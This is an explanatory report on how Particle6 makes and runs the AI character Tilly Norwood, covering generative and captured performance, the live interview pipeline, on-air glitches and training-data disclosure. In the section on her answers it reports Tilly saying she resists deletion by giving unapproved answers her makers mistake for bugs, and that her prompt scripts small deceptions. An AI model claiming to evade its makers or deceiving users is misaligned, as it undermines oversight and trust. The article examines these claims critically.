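*An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 1)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026), the first half of the magazine profile reprinted on Rick on Theater, includes a generative prompt that puts Tilly in a chase scene, looking over her shoulder and shouting, "They're after us!" Van der Velden told Priestley that with prompting "you might get lucky and get a good performance", or you might not. She compared capture to the film *Avatar* and said the studio combines prompting and capture.

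"Hybrid" could mean switching methods between shots or using both in a single shot, with van der Velden's movements guiding the model while a prompt supplies the costume and the room. She didn't say which. She said the studio had started using capture only about three months earlier, and TheWrap also described the capability as new in March 2026, so Tilly's screen acting in 2025 was probably all generative.

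### The 2025 sketch, from script to edit

"AI Commissioner" lasts about two minutes. Television executives boast of making a show with AI for less than the catering budget of *The Bear*, then reveal that they have cast Tilly, who waves and smiles. One executive says, "She'll do anything I say."

Van der Velden started with the script. She told Broadcast International that she briefed ChatGPT on the topics, the audience and what is funny about television, much as she would brief a human writer. She responded to its ideas as an executive producer would, and revised the script after feedback from many people. Then she divided the lines among the characters, who at one point numbered almost 20, and worked on prompts for how each should speak. She estimated that the sketch took her about a month.

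Broadcast International printed this list of software with the article:

| Program | Job on the sketch |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Drafting and polishing the script |
| Veo 3 | Characters and voices, as video made from a written prompt or from still frames |
| Seedance | Video made from still images |
| Imagen 4 | Still pictures of characters |
| Runway with Flux | Copies and variations of characters, and variations of settings |
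| ElevenLabs | Copying and repairing voices |
| Adobe Podcast | Repairing sound |
| Premiere Pro | Editing and adjusting colour |
| Topaz Bloom | Enlarging still images |
| Topaz Video AI | Enlarging video |

The article reaches its total of ten by counting Runway and Flux as one. Premiere Pro is an ordinary editing program that film-makers used long before generative AI.

Most of the acting came from Veo 3 and Seedance, and the other programs were used to prepare material for them or edit their output. Veo 3 generates sound and picture together, so a character's delivery of a line and facial expression are produced at the same time. If the expression is right but the stress falls on the wrong word, the studio can regenerate the whole clip and might lose the expression, or it can replace only the voice, in which case the lips may not match.

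Van der Velden wanted the sketch's narrator to sound more doubtful in the mis-stressed line about crying on Graham Norton's show. A human actor given that note would work out how to show doubt, but the model produced a more doubtful reading because its training had linked descriptions of doubt with certain sounds and movements. Nobody performed the line, though van der Velden did a large part of a director's job by writing the instruction and judging the result.

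This makes late changes easy. On an ordinary shoot, adding a new line means bringing the actor back. Van der Velden said that with AI she could still rewrite the script during the edit: "You can just say, oh, change that line completely."

The acting in the early clips was also undemanding. Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (1 October 2025) noted that Tilly only delivered monologues to the camera, so it was unclear whether she could play a scene with anyone else. A monologue avoids two difficulties of a two-person scene, in which each character has to look in the right direction and react at the right moment.

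Other AI studios worked in a similar way at the time. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* describes how the Dor Brothers, a Berlin studio, used chatbots to write prompts, image generators to turn the prompts into stills, and Runway or Veo 3 to turn the stills into clips. At Genre.ai, chief executive PJ Accetturo had a chatbot write prompts for no more than five shots at a time because he found the quality dropped beyond that. He repeated the full description of the scene in every prompt to keep the shots consistent.

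Most of the generators on Particle6's list now have successors. Google released Veo 3.1 in October 2025, and its newer image generators are part of the Gemini family, not Imagen. Flux 2 followed in November 2025, Runway has released newer video models, and OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the language model behind ChatGPT. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 caused the most alarm in Hollywood. TheWrap reported that one user had quickly made a realistic clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise in a fist fight, and that studios responded with cease-and-desist letters. The sketch is therefore still a good guide to the order of work, but it doesn't reliably show the quality Particle6 could get in 2026.

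### A break-up scene in four seconds

*An Interview with Tilly Norwood (Part 2)* (Brodesser-Akner, 2026) includes an outsider's account of directing Tilly in generative mode. When Brodesser-Akner asked her to act out a break-up, four versions appeared within four seconds, "most of them passable, none of them great".

That is very fast. In 2025, people using Veo 3 often waited a minute or more for one eight-second clip. Particle6 may have had a faster model by the spring of 2026, or the takes may have been short or low-resolution. The profile doesn't name the tool.

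The four versions were probably generated from different random noise, so none of them built on the one before, whereas an actor can build on earlier takes. The request also lacked details a script would establish, such as what caused the break-up and whether the character is relieved or furious. Given only "a break-up", a model is likely to produce a typical one, which could be why the results were only passable.

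In a profile published in May 2026, Brodesser-Akner called Tilly's acting "wobbly" overall and reported feeling no real emotion while watching her beyond some emptiness and a little dread. Brodesser-Akner wrote that Tilly couldn't be in *Citizen Kane* but would do for a streaming show that people half-watch while on their phones. The profile also says that AI acting had improved enormously in a year and that something like a real performance was only a matter of time. This is one critic's opinion of an early test, though Brodesser-Akner had closer access than most reviewers.

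### Performance capture without sensors

Older motion-capture systems usually record an actor wearing a suit covered in markers or sensors. According to Brodesser-Akner, van der Velden simply acts while cameras film her. Particle6 hasn't named the software that turns this footage into Tilly, but other developers have published methods for doing the same job. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described one system, Wan-Animate, in September 2025. It works roughly like this:

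1. The user supplies a video of an actor and a still picture of the character.
2. One program finds the actor's joints in every frame and draws a stick figure through them.
3. A second network looks at the actor's face in every frame and turns the expression into a list of numbers.
4. A video diffusion model generates new frames. It takes the character's appearance from the still, her position from the stick figure and her expression from the numbers.

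The actor and the character rarely have the same proportions, so the software may need to resize the stick figure. For a forearm, it can use

new wrist = new elbow + r·(wrist − elbow),

where r is the length of the character's forearm divided by the length of the actor's. Suppose the actor's wrist is 30 pixels to the right of her elbow and 40 below it, and r is 0.9. The character's wrist then goes 27 pixels to the right of her elbow and 36 below. Her arm is shorter but points the same way.

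The face is harder, because the expression numbers should describe a smile but not the person smiling. Developers can train the model on ordinary videos that each show one person. They use one frame as the character picture and adjust the weights until the model can rebuild the rest of the video from that frame, the stick figures and the expression numbers. If the numbers also recorded jaw shape, van der Velden's jaw would start to appear on Tilly. To reduce this effect, developers keep the list of numbers short and vary the size and colour of the face pictures during training.

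Wan-Animate can also put the character into the actor's original footage, keeping the room and adjusting the light on her to match. With a tool like this, a studio could film on a real set and replace only the performer. Tom's Guide reported that Particle6 often combines live-action footage with AI-driven reconstruction, which might involve something similar.

Van der Velden does the acting during capture, including the timing, gestures and direction of gaze. The process only partly resembles the one used on *Avatar*, where the actors' movements drove detailed digital models that artists had built and could correct by hand. In a system like Wan-Animate, the model generates Tilly afresh from a simplified record of what the actor did. If van der Velden's chin trembles and the expression numbers don't record it, Tilly's chin stays still. The model also has to generate anything the record leaves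 out, such as how Tilly's hair swings when she turns.

The studio can also change the result afterwards. Brodesser-Akner raises the concern that AI makes it possible to alter actors' performances in post-production without their permission. This hardly applies to Tilly while the head of Particle6 performs her, but it would matter much more to an actor the company hired for the role.

### "Take the Lead"

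The March 2026 music video was the first Tilly production for which Particle6 publicly credited performance capture. The company's press release for the video, *AI SUPERSTAR TILLY NORWOOD DROPS DEBUT MUSICAL COMEDY VIDEO* (2026), listed performance capture among techniques "only available this year". That claim is too strong, because similar tools were already available from Runway, one of the companies whose tools Particle6 had used for the sketch. In October 2024, Runway released Act-One, which transfers a filmed actor's facial expressions to a character. Its successor, Act-Two, added body movement in July 2025. Particle6 may have meant that the technique had only now become good enough for its purposes.

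In the four-minute video, Tilly performs in a stadium, appears on talk shows and rides an inflatable flamingo through the clouds. The song came from Suno, an AI music generator, and van der Velden acted it out. Particle6 describes the method on its project page as van der Velden's performance "with AI post-production layered on top".

Eighteen people worked on the video, according to its opening caption. They included a director, a production designer, a costume designer, a comedy writer, an editor, a "creative prompter" and an actor. In her estimate for the 2025 sketch, Van der Velden mentioned only her own month of work, so the newer method doesn't seem to have reduced the number of people needed. But the release doesn't specify how long the 18 worked or how many were full-time, and the video is longer and much more elaborate than the sketch.

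The best public evidence of capture is a clip that Particle6 posted on Instagram the day after the video came out. Tilly sings in the top half of the screen while van der Velden acts the same lines below, so viewers can compare their gestures. Both throw a tight-fisted punch on the word "fake". However, the studio chose the excerpt, and it doesn't show how much of the four-minute video used capture. Brodesser-Akner called the comments on the video "predictably savage", but many people had been angry about Tilly for months, so the comments are a poor measure of the acting.

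### The Hollywood director's test scenes

In a more serious trial in London, a Hollywood director made several scenes with Tilly for the pilot of a workplace drama whose characters can see what they imagine. The director spoke anonymously to Brodesser-Akner, whose profile reveals only that the director's films have taken at least $250 million at the box office. Particle6 hired a director of photography, a costume designer and a composer, and its team created two more AI characters for the scenes.

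Van der Velden played Tilly through capture. The director thought she was a good actor who took notes well, but seemed to be staying anonymous mainly out of uncertainty about whether the work would be good. Brodesser-Akner, who never saw the scenes, reports that they went well. The profile doesn't explain whether actors played the other two parts or a model generated them. If a model did, van der Velden may have had no one to react to.

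Considine reported that months of tests convinced Particle6 that Tilly could lead a film, and these scenes were probably among those tests. Without seeing them, other people can't judge whether the studio was right. In March, van der Velden had told TheWrap that the public would see Tilly acting within a couple of months. Particle6's website for Tilly lists a 2026 film called *Audition Tape* but gives no description or credits.

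Van der Velden has said that she wanted to play many different characters through Tilly. Brodesser-Akner suggests that Tilly gave van der Velden the acting career she had missed, but van der Velden strongly rejects this interpretation. The method lets an actor play someone who looks nothing like her. Van der Velden told TheWrap that unknown actors could become famous by performing well-known characters this way. Established actors could use digital twins of themselves, working in pyjamas while software added the costume, the make-up and a setting such as a castle. She thought many would enjoy it because it is "more like a rehearsal room". In FEED (2026), a magazine for the broadcasting industry, she said that actors should be ready to do motion capture and license their digital avatars.

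If Particle6 relies mainly on capture, "AI actress" is a misleading description of Tilly, who is closer to an elaborate costume. Each role would need at least one human performer, though one person could play several roles and the studio could still generate the extras.

Guy Ronen, chief operating officer of the AI company Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that the technology still struggled with live action, particularly the nuances of a performance. TheWrap also reported a survey by the research firm NRG in which 56 per cent of people thought AI actors would never match a human performance. It didn't report whether respondents meant characters generated from prompts or characters driven by a human performer.

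### Why 90 minutes is harder than two

Particle6 has said little about how it will make *Misaligned*. When it announced the film, it promised training for crew members new to AI and said the film would showcase "the very latest tools", but it didn't name the tools or say whether van der Velden would play Tilly.

IBM predicts that the film will mix generated scenes with capture. This is still a guess, but a reasonable one, since van der Velden had already described using a hybrid. Capture would suit close-ups and long conversations, where timing matters most, while prompts might be enough for a distant figure crossing a square.

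A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Suppose the sketch and the film both cut to a new shot every five seconds, and Tilly is in every shot. Suppose also that the studio discards clips at the rate Genre.ai did on its advertisement, and that one finished shot in 100 has a visible mistake in her face that nobody catches.

| | Two-minute sketch | 90-minute film |
|---|---|---|
| Finished shots | 24 | 1,080 |
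| Clips generated | 480 to 640 | 21,600 to 28,800 |
| Expected shots with a mistake | 0.24 | 10.8 |
| Chance of no mistakes at all | 79% | 0.002% |

The last row is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of shots. For the film to match the sketch's 79 per cent chance, the studio could let through only about one bad shot in every 4,500.

None of these figures comes from Particle6. A real film would have many shots without Tilly. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a model that gets her teeth wrong in one shot will probably get them wrong in similar shots. An audience may forgive ten small mistakes, especially in a comedy about an AI character.

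The amount of work is less of an obstacle. At the sketch's rate of two minutes a month, one person would need 45 months to make 90 minutes. In theory, 30 people could do it in six weeks, although they would have to keep Tilly consistent across all their work.

Particle6 would also have to make Tilly's performance develop over the course of a film. If Tilly hides her shame in the twentieth minute and admits it in the seventieth, the second scene depends on how the first was played. Van der Velden can remember how she played the earlier scene, while a video model keeps no record of it. That is a good reason to use performance capture for the main dramatic scenes, even if prompting is quicker.

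IBM also expects the studio to need a reliable record of which model generated which shot. In practice, that would mean saving the model's version, the prompt, the seed, the reference images and any footage of the actor. The team could then try to match the original shot if the director wanted to change a line six months later, though this might fail because technology companies withdraw old models. Particle6's publicist expected production to take about a year, and Google replaced Veo 3 with Veo 3.1 in about five months. Always using the latest tools could therefore make it harder to keep Tilly the same from the first scene to the last.

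Little further news of the production had appeared by late November 2026. *AI actress Tilly Norwood hints that she can tell lies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the interactive version of Tilly told Fortune at a conference in Lisbon that she was making her feature debut and looking for a love interest, but only another actor's digital twin. This might be a hint about the casting or a joke from a chatbot instructed to be charming. Edwards found her impressive as a demonstration but told actors that their jobs were safe for now, though he was judging her conversation and hadn't seen her act in the film.

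## How she speaks, sings and answers questions

Several programs have produced Tilly Norwood's voice. In the 2025 sketch, Veo 3 generated her speech along with the picture, and Particle6 used ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software to copy and repair voices. Suno generated the singing in "Take the Lead". In live interviews, a language model writes her answers and a speech program reads them aloud.

A text-to-speech program first determines how to pronounce the words, such as whether "read" rhymes with "bed" or "bead". A neural network then predicts the pitch, pace and pauses, and a final stage turns the prediction into a sound wave, usually tens of thousands of numbers per second of speech. Developers train the network on recordings paired with transcripts. A written line often doesn't show which word to stress, so the program has to predict it.

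To copy a voice, the software needs a recording of it. One common method uses a second network to reduce the recording to a list of numbers that represent the tone and accent but not the words. The speech program takes that list along with the text, much as an image model takes a reference image along with a prompt. About a minute of clear speech can be enough, and the speech program's weights don't change. A closer copy usually requires a longer recording and some fine-tuning, which does change the weights.

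A copied voice doesn't have to come from a real person. Veo 3 made each clip of the sketch separately, so a character could easily have sounded different from one clip to the next. The studio may have copied the voice from one good clip and used it to redo the others, which would explain why it needed voice copying for a generated cast. ElevenLabs can also create a voice from a written description.

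Nobody appears to have publicly identified a real speaker as the source of Tilly's voice. It could be Van der Velden, whom the studio could easily record, but that is only a guess. The accent, which Brodesser-Akner calls "posh", isn't evidence of a real source, because a speech program can produce it without copying a particular person.

Tilly's singing voice may have no connection with her speaking voice, because Suno generates the singer and the band together from lyrics and a description of a style. Particle6 could have altered the vocal afterwards to match Tilly's speech, though it doesn't seem to have described doing so. Brodesser-Akner reports that van der Velden generated the song by feeding ChatGPT an essay she had written for Variety defending Tilly. That fits with Suno's role if ChatGPT wrote the lyrics and Suno set them to music.

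### One question, step by step

In interactive mode, Tilly appears on a screen like someone on a video call, in front of a blank background. In their second interview, Brodesser-Akner asked whether she was trying to take other actors' jobs. No, Tilly answered, she was there to do "a kind of performance that only exists because I'm artificial". Systems of this type usually produce a reply as follows:

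1. A speech-recognition program turns the question into text and judges when the speaker has finished.
2. A vision model analyses frames from the camera and picks out the people, their expressions and the room.
3. The software assembles one long prompt from the character's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the information from the camera and the new question.
4. A language model writes the reply, a word or part of a word at a time.
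5. A text-to-speech program reads out the first phrase while the language model is still writing the rest.
6. A face model generates frames of Tilly with a mouth that fits the sound.

The standing instructions give the reply Tilly's personality. Edwards describes her as a 15-page prompt that van der Velden perfected over thousands of tries, which is strong evidence that her personality comes from a document rather than from training. The document may also be a large part of DeepFame, the "personality engine" that Particle6 says is its own.

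Van der Velden told Edwards that the prompt works equally well on any of the major language models. If so, the system must be a chain of separate parts, because the studio can replace one language model with another. Some newer products don't allow this. Tavus, which sells AI characters for video calls, describes its Griffin model as seeing, hearing and talking all at once. Tavus says 48 per cent of people who had a one-minute call with Griffin, without knowing what it was, believed they had been talking to a real person.

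Which companies supply the parts is less clear. Particle6's staff worked on Tilly's prompts in ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, so an OpenAI model probably generated her answers then. ElevenLabs is a natural candidate for the voice, since the studio had already used it. Tavus is a plausible candidate for the face. It lets customers plug in their own language model and an ElevenLabs voice, and its Raven-1 model detects expressions, gaze and objects on camera.

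Tavus also advertises more than 30 languages and a lasting memory. *Tilly Norwood finds her voice* (Priestley, 2026) reports Particle6's claim that Tilly speaks about 30 languages and remembers previous conversations. But rival companies sell similar features, so the match is weak evidence that Tilly uses Tavus. Xicoia has advertised for someone to manage outside partners for conversation, voice and avatars, which is a better reason to think that it buys these parts from other companies, whoever they are.

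The memory does not require any training either. Software can save a transcript or notes after each call and add them to the prompt for the next one. If someone deleted these records, Tilly would have no information from earlier calls.

There is good evidence that Tilly can respond to what a camera picks up. At the Lisbon conference, she greeted Edwards by mentioning a pink shirt and asked whether they were at Web Summit, apparently because the event's logo was in the background. Van der Velden confirmed that nobody had told Tilly the location. Tilly also complimented van der Velden's "lovely blonde hair". Van der Velden said that the prompt specifies a warm personality but doesn't contain the compliment.

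### Fitting a reply into half a second

In ordinary conversation, people typically leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers. skills.sh's *tavus overview*, a summary for developers of Tavus's products, lists about 600 milliseconds from one utterance to the next. That leaves little time for the separate steps, judging by published figures for some of them.

| Step | Published figure | Running total |
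|---|---|---|
| Making sure the speaker has finished | 500 ms of silence, a default setting in OpenAI's voice interface for developers | 500 ms |
| Starting to speak | About 75 ms, ElevenLabs' figure for its fast Flash model | 575 ms |
| Showing one frame of the face | 40 ms, at 25 frames a second | 615 ms |

This is already over 600 milliseconds, not counting the internet connection or the time the language model takes to write a reply. The figures come from different companies, so they don't measure Tilly herself, but they show that a chain this fast can't wait for a long silence before it begins. It has to predict from the words and intonation that the speaker is about to stop.

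When the prediction is wrong, the character talks over people. Tavus was already promising a delay of less than a second in 2024, in hassaanr's post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *A real time AI video agent with under 1 second of latency*. One reader who tried two of the characters complained that both interrupted themselves a lot.

The need for speed also limits how the face is animated. When Veo 3 makes a clip, it generates the frames together, so a smile at the end can affect how the mouth moves at the start. In a live call, Tilly begins a sentence before the language model has finished writing it, and the interviewer may interrupt at any moment. The face model can use only the frames it has already made and perhaps a fraction of a second of upcoming speech, and it can't correct frames the viewer has already seen.

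Small errors can build up from one frame to the next. Suppose each new frame made Tilly's head 0.1 per cent larger than the one before. After a ten-second answer, or 250 frames, the head would be 1.001²⁵⁰ ≈ 1.28 times its original size. Developers limit this drift by making the model refer back to a fixed picture of the character. A plain background also helps because it has no objects that the model must keep in place.

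### What went wrong in the interviews

When Brodesser-Akner first interviewed Tilly, Tilly's head swelled and shrank back within about a second of each question, and a long pause followed before she answered. The timing suggests a fault when the system switched from showing her listening to preparing her reply. If her head was a slightly different size in the two stretches of video, blending them could have made it bulge briefly. A poor internet connection may also have caused the problem.

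Tilly's pauses are consistent with a system that ran its steps one after another. OpenAI reported in 2024 that an older voice version of ChatGPT, which passed each question through three separate models, took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Brodesser-Akner doesn't say how long Tilly's pauses lasted.

Mark Whelan, who runs strategy and operations at Particle6, read the transcript, adjusted the prompts in ChatGPT and asked it how to make Tilly feel like "a more natural human being". By the next day, her head was steady and her pauses were shorter. The new instructions could have shortened the pauses, for instance by telling the language model to open with a brief phrase that the speech program can start on. They probably didn't stop her head from swelling, because in this kind of system the instructions go to the language model and a different model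 draws the face. Whelan or a colleague may also have changed a setting, or the connection may have been better. The profile doesn't explain which.

The prompt edits probably had more effect on her manner. On the first day she told Brodesser-Akner that journalists "ask for honesty, then flinch when it arrives". On the second, she gave long and fairly sensible answers about labour policy and the risks of AI. This overnight change fits with her character being defined in a text file.

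Her best-known failure came in September 2026 on the British broadcaster Piers Morgan's show. The actor Tom Conti, a fellow guest, asked whether the other performers in *Misaligned* were real. Tilly began to explain that it was a hybrid production, "which means", and then switched to Cantonese. Alston (2026) quotes two explanations in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview*. Tilly told Morgan that she'd had "a little hiccup" and that her wires sometimes got crossed. Van der Velden told Deadline that Tilly was "autonomous after all", was a bit of a show-off and had probably wanted to display her languages.

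Neither explanation is technical. Van der Velden introduced hers with "I'm guessing", although according to Alston's headline she called the switch intentional. Tilly is autonomous only in that nobody approves each reply before she gives it, which doesn't mean that she can want to show off. *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Stuns Piers Morgan After Glitching Mid-Interview* (Bryant, 2026) treats the episode as a fault, which is more likely.

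The fault was probably in the language model. A text-to-speech program doesn't normally translate, so with the wrong language setting it would have mispronounced the English words. To produce real Cantonese, an earlier part of the system must have written Chinese. Language models learn from text in many languages and sometimes switch partway through an answer. A misheard question is a less likely explanation, because Tilly had already answered part of it in English. A translation of the Cantonese would show whether it finished the sentence about the hybrid production, which would mean the model had continued the same answer in another language.

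HuffPost Greece reported that at her first virtual press conference, on 14 September, Tilly answered comfortably in French, Italian and German but refused to improvise when asked. Particle6 doesn't seem to have explained the refusal. Any major language model will invent a scene on request, so the cause can't be an inability to produce the words. Her standing instructions may forbid improvising, perhaps to stop reporters from getting her to say something embarrassing. Or the live system may be built only for talking. When Brodesser-Akner had her act a break-up, Tilly was in generative mode, which uses different tools.

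Smaller mistakes are also informative. In the first magazine interview, Tilly addressed "you two" when three people were in the picture. When Edwards asked over a poor connection whether she could see them, she replied, "Loud and clear!" That is a stock answer to whether she could hear them, and a language model could easily produce it by following the usual pattern of such exchanges. She also offered to do "a very good read of a person in their grave". The language model may have written that, or the speech program may have garbled a more sensible word.

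In CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* (2026), Leigh Kiniry reports that within a minute Tilly could tell her exact age and the region of the United States she came from. Kiniry's accent could have revealed the region. Her exact age is harder to explain, because software that estimates age from a face is usually out by a few years. This suggests either luck or information from a source other than her image. For example, if the studio had given Tilly the reporter's name in advance, a web search might have revealed her age.

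### The public chat

In September 2026, Particle6 also let the public talk to her. It announced a short live experiment, starting on 16 September, to see how people dealt with an interactive AI performer. Her website called the service "Talking Tilly". It showed the notice "Tilly is an AI character" above the button and linked to terms, privacy and safety pages at the bottom.

The checks were stricter than the notice suggests. Loupia (2026) reported in *Vous voulez parler à cette actrice IA ?*, for the French technology site Clubic, that Xicoia scanned every caller's face to check their age, wherever in the world they were, and then analysed their emotions throughout the call. The age check is a safeguard, but the emotion analysis is better understood as part of the performance, since it gives the language model something to remark on. It also means that callers provide information about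 their emotions as well as their questions.

Liv Lunt tried the chat for The Boar, the University of Warwick's student newspaper. The first two minutes were free, and a longer call cost a small fee. In *AI “actor” Tilly Norwood says she is “not a threat”*, Lunt (2026) writes that Tilly often repeated sentences, mostly agreed with the caller and seemed like "a more sophisticated Siri". When Lunt brought up British politics, Tilly changed the subject to her managers. This suggests an instruction to avoid politics, though the model may just have answered badly. Lunt suspected that the interviews would be used to train other AI systems, but gave no evidence.

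Loupia reported that the service would close permanently on 27 September, but Lunt's article, published on 29 September, still describes it as open. Van der Velden brought Tilly to Lisbon in November, so Particle6 must have kept a version for its own use whether or not the service closed. Van der Velden told Edwards that Tilly "holds to her guardrails very well", but did not list them.

### What her answers can prove

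Brodesser-Akner asked Tilly whether she had any acting training. Tilly replied that she was built out of scripts, interviews, performance patterns and "all that lovely stolen furniture from culture". Rick on Theater, which reprinted the interview, took this as an admission that the material was stolen.

It isn't one, because of how the model arrived at the words. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given everything before it. The probability of a whole reply is

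P(reply) = P(w₁ | C) × P(w₂ | C, w₁) × P(w₃ | C, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the words of the reply and C is the whole prompt, including the standing instructions and the interviewer's question. Nothing in this calculation consults a list of training data. The model has certainly learned from text about AI, which includes many accusations of theft, and its instructions ask for a witty character. "Stolen furniture" is a good line for such a character whether or not anyone stole anything.

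The remark is even weaker evidence about her acting because the language model that wrote it is a different program from the video model that generates her performances, and has no access to that model's weights or its makers' files. Particle6 could also reverse the answer by adding a sentence to the prompt, without changing the training data.

In "Take the Lead", Tilly sings, "But I am still human, make no mistake". Listeners don't take this as a factual claim because it is a lyric. An interview answer sounds more like testimony, but it is also text that a program generated for a character.

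Language models may have some knowledge of themselves. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when they planted a concept in the internal activity of their model Claude Opus 4.1, it could detect and name the concept in about a fifth of trials. But detecting something in the current calculation is very different from remembering which films or photographs were used in training, and a one-in-five success rate would be too low to rely on even for the easier task.

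Her remarks about lying and deletion have the same weakness. Tilly first told Edwards that she didn't worry about being deleted. When Edwards asked how she would avoid it, which called for a plan, she replied, "Oh, I've already started," and described giving unapproved answers that her makers mistake for bugs. This contradicts what she told Brodesser-Akner in the spring, that she had no "private agency" or "secret goals", though each answer suited the question she was asked.

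Van der Velden said that Tilly's taste for "a little lie or a tiny deception" is written into the prompt as part of the character, and is "not something she developed independently". This explanation is much better than Van der Velden's explanation for the Cantonese, because it identifies a text that the studio controls. It also gives readers a reason to distrust everything else Tilly says about herself, since her makers have instructed her to tell small lies.

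An AI system may still be able to deceive people or resist being switched off, and the way to find out is to look at what it can do. A program that only produces words for a speech program to read can't copy itself to another computer. Tavus does let customers' characters submit forms, fetch records and operate other software during a call. If Particle6 had connected Tilly to tools like that, a list of them would reveal far more about what she can do than any interview. There is no public sign that it has given her anything that could prevent her deletion.

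Tilly's answers are better evidence about her instructions. The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland* (2026) reported that at the Zurich Film Festival in September, she named Tom Holland and Olivia Colman as actors she would like to work with, "but only if it were their digital twins joining me in an AI production". Two months later, she told Edwards nearly the same condition would apply to a love interest, in almost the same words. She also proposed separate awards for AI performers both at the September press conference and to Lunt. This repetition suggests that Particle6 wrote these positions into the prompt. Her answer about a love interest therefore looks more like a prepared line about not taking actors' jobs than news about the casting of *Misaligned*.

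## What the tools behind her learned from

Court filings, leaks and developers' own documents can reveal what at least some of Tilly's tools learned from, which her line about "stolen furniture" can't. The training data differs from tool to tool because each developer chose its own.

The software list for the 2025 sketch includes ChatGPT, Veo 3, Imagen 4, Seedance, Runway, Flux and ElevenLabs. Suno generated the song in "Take the Lead". According to the profile by Brodesser-Akner, the interactive version of Tilly uses ElevenLabs for her voice, ChatGPT for her brain, and Tavus to combine them. Her features alone were only weak evidence that she ran on Tavus's products.

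The table shows what was public by early December 2026.

| Tool | What the developer says | What admissions, courts or reporters have established | What people allege | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | "Audio, video, and image data" | Google trains it on some YouTube videos | Use of performers' work without permission | Which videos, and whether they include films or series |
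| Imagen 4 | Captioned images | The first Imagen learned partly from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images | Infringement of photographers' and illustrators' copyright | Version 4's sources |
| Seedance | An EU summary for version 2.0 | Nothing about particular films or series | Mass use of studios' works; scraping of YouTube for ByteDance's video models | The 2025 version's sources |
| Runway | Few details | A leaked list of YouTube channels and pirate sites, for an earlier model | Infringement of artists' copyright | How much of the list Runway used, and what its later models learned from |
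| Flux | "A proprietary mix" of data | Size ranges for the later FLUX 3 | No prominent claim | The 2025 version's sources |
| ElevenLabs | It may train on customers' recordings | Little about its original data | Use of two narrators' audiobooks | Most of its sources |
| Suno | User content, licensed music and other data | Tens of millions of recordings, some from YouTube | That its newest models still depend on unlicensed music | The full list of recordings |
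| ChatGPT | Broad categories, no named datasets | OpenAI used copyrighted works | That this copying broke the law | The full list of works |
| Tavus | Few details | Nothing | No prominent claim | Almost everything |

### What the disclosure laws require

The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), or AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about the training data of any generative AI system they have released to Californians since January 2022. The law took effect in January 2026. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists 12 required items, including the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points and whether the datasets include copyrighted material.

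But the law requires only a "high-level summary", and developers have taken advantage of that. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* covers the whole Flux family in three paragraphs. The company describes "a proprietary mix of textual and image data", some of it from third parties and paid contractors, and says it started collecting in "approximately 2024". It names no source or owner and doesn't mention copyright. OpenAI touched on all 12 items in its summary, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that it identified no specific dataset.

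The European Union's AI Act asks for more. It requires developers of general-purpose models to fill in a template, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says should help copyright holders exercise their rights. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, developers must disclose their main datasets and describe their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. They must also summarise the top 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

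In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro models, Google described its web sources as "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It named no domains, although a list of them could tell an actor a great deal, and it didn't mention YouTube. It listed "performances" among the kinds of video the models learned from, but didn't say whose.

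Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the training data for the new FLUX 3 included more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. The company used no crawlers of its own. Some of the data came through "confidential commercial agreements", so readers can't find out how the suppliers got it.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) proposed a way of grading these documents in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin keeps a running list of the results, *GPAI Training Transparency*, with one grade for transparency and a second for usefulness. FLUX 3 gets a B and a C, OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 a C+ and a D+, and Seedance 2.0 a C and a D+. The Swiss language model Apertus gets an A and an A+ with the same template, so the template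 doesn't explain the lower grades. The lab found 80 summaries but couldn't find 46 others that it thinks the law requires, including those for Veo 3.1, Imagen 4 Fast and FLUX.2. It has no entries for Runway, ElevenLabs, Suno or Tavus, perhaps because it doesn't count their products as general-purpose models.

Readers would learn little about the 2025 sketch even from perfect summaries. Developers have until August 2027 to document models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Particle6 released the sketch in late July 2025, so every model it used was already available, and the developers probably don't owe summaries for those versions yet. Most of what they have published describes later models, though some of these are derived from the older ones. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures generated by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, so the older models' training data still has some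 influence.

### Veo and YouTube

Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes the training data as "audio, video, and image data". It gives more detail about how Google prepared the data. Google used its Gemini models to caption the clips at several levels of detail, and filtered out unsafe material, poor-quality footage and near-duplicates.

The captions matter for Tilly's acting because Veo learned what to associate with a word like "doubtful" at least partly from another AI model's descriptions. Google DeepMind's later model card for Veo 3.1 Lite (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the training data.

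Journalists have reported more about the training data than the model card discloses. In June 2025, CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* reported, citing an unnamed source, that Google was using YouTube's catalogue of 20 billion videos to train Gemini and Veo 3. Google confirmed that it trains AI models on YouTube videos, but said that it uses only a subset (1 per cent of the catalogue would be 200 million videos) and honours its agreements with creators and media companies.

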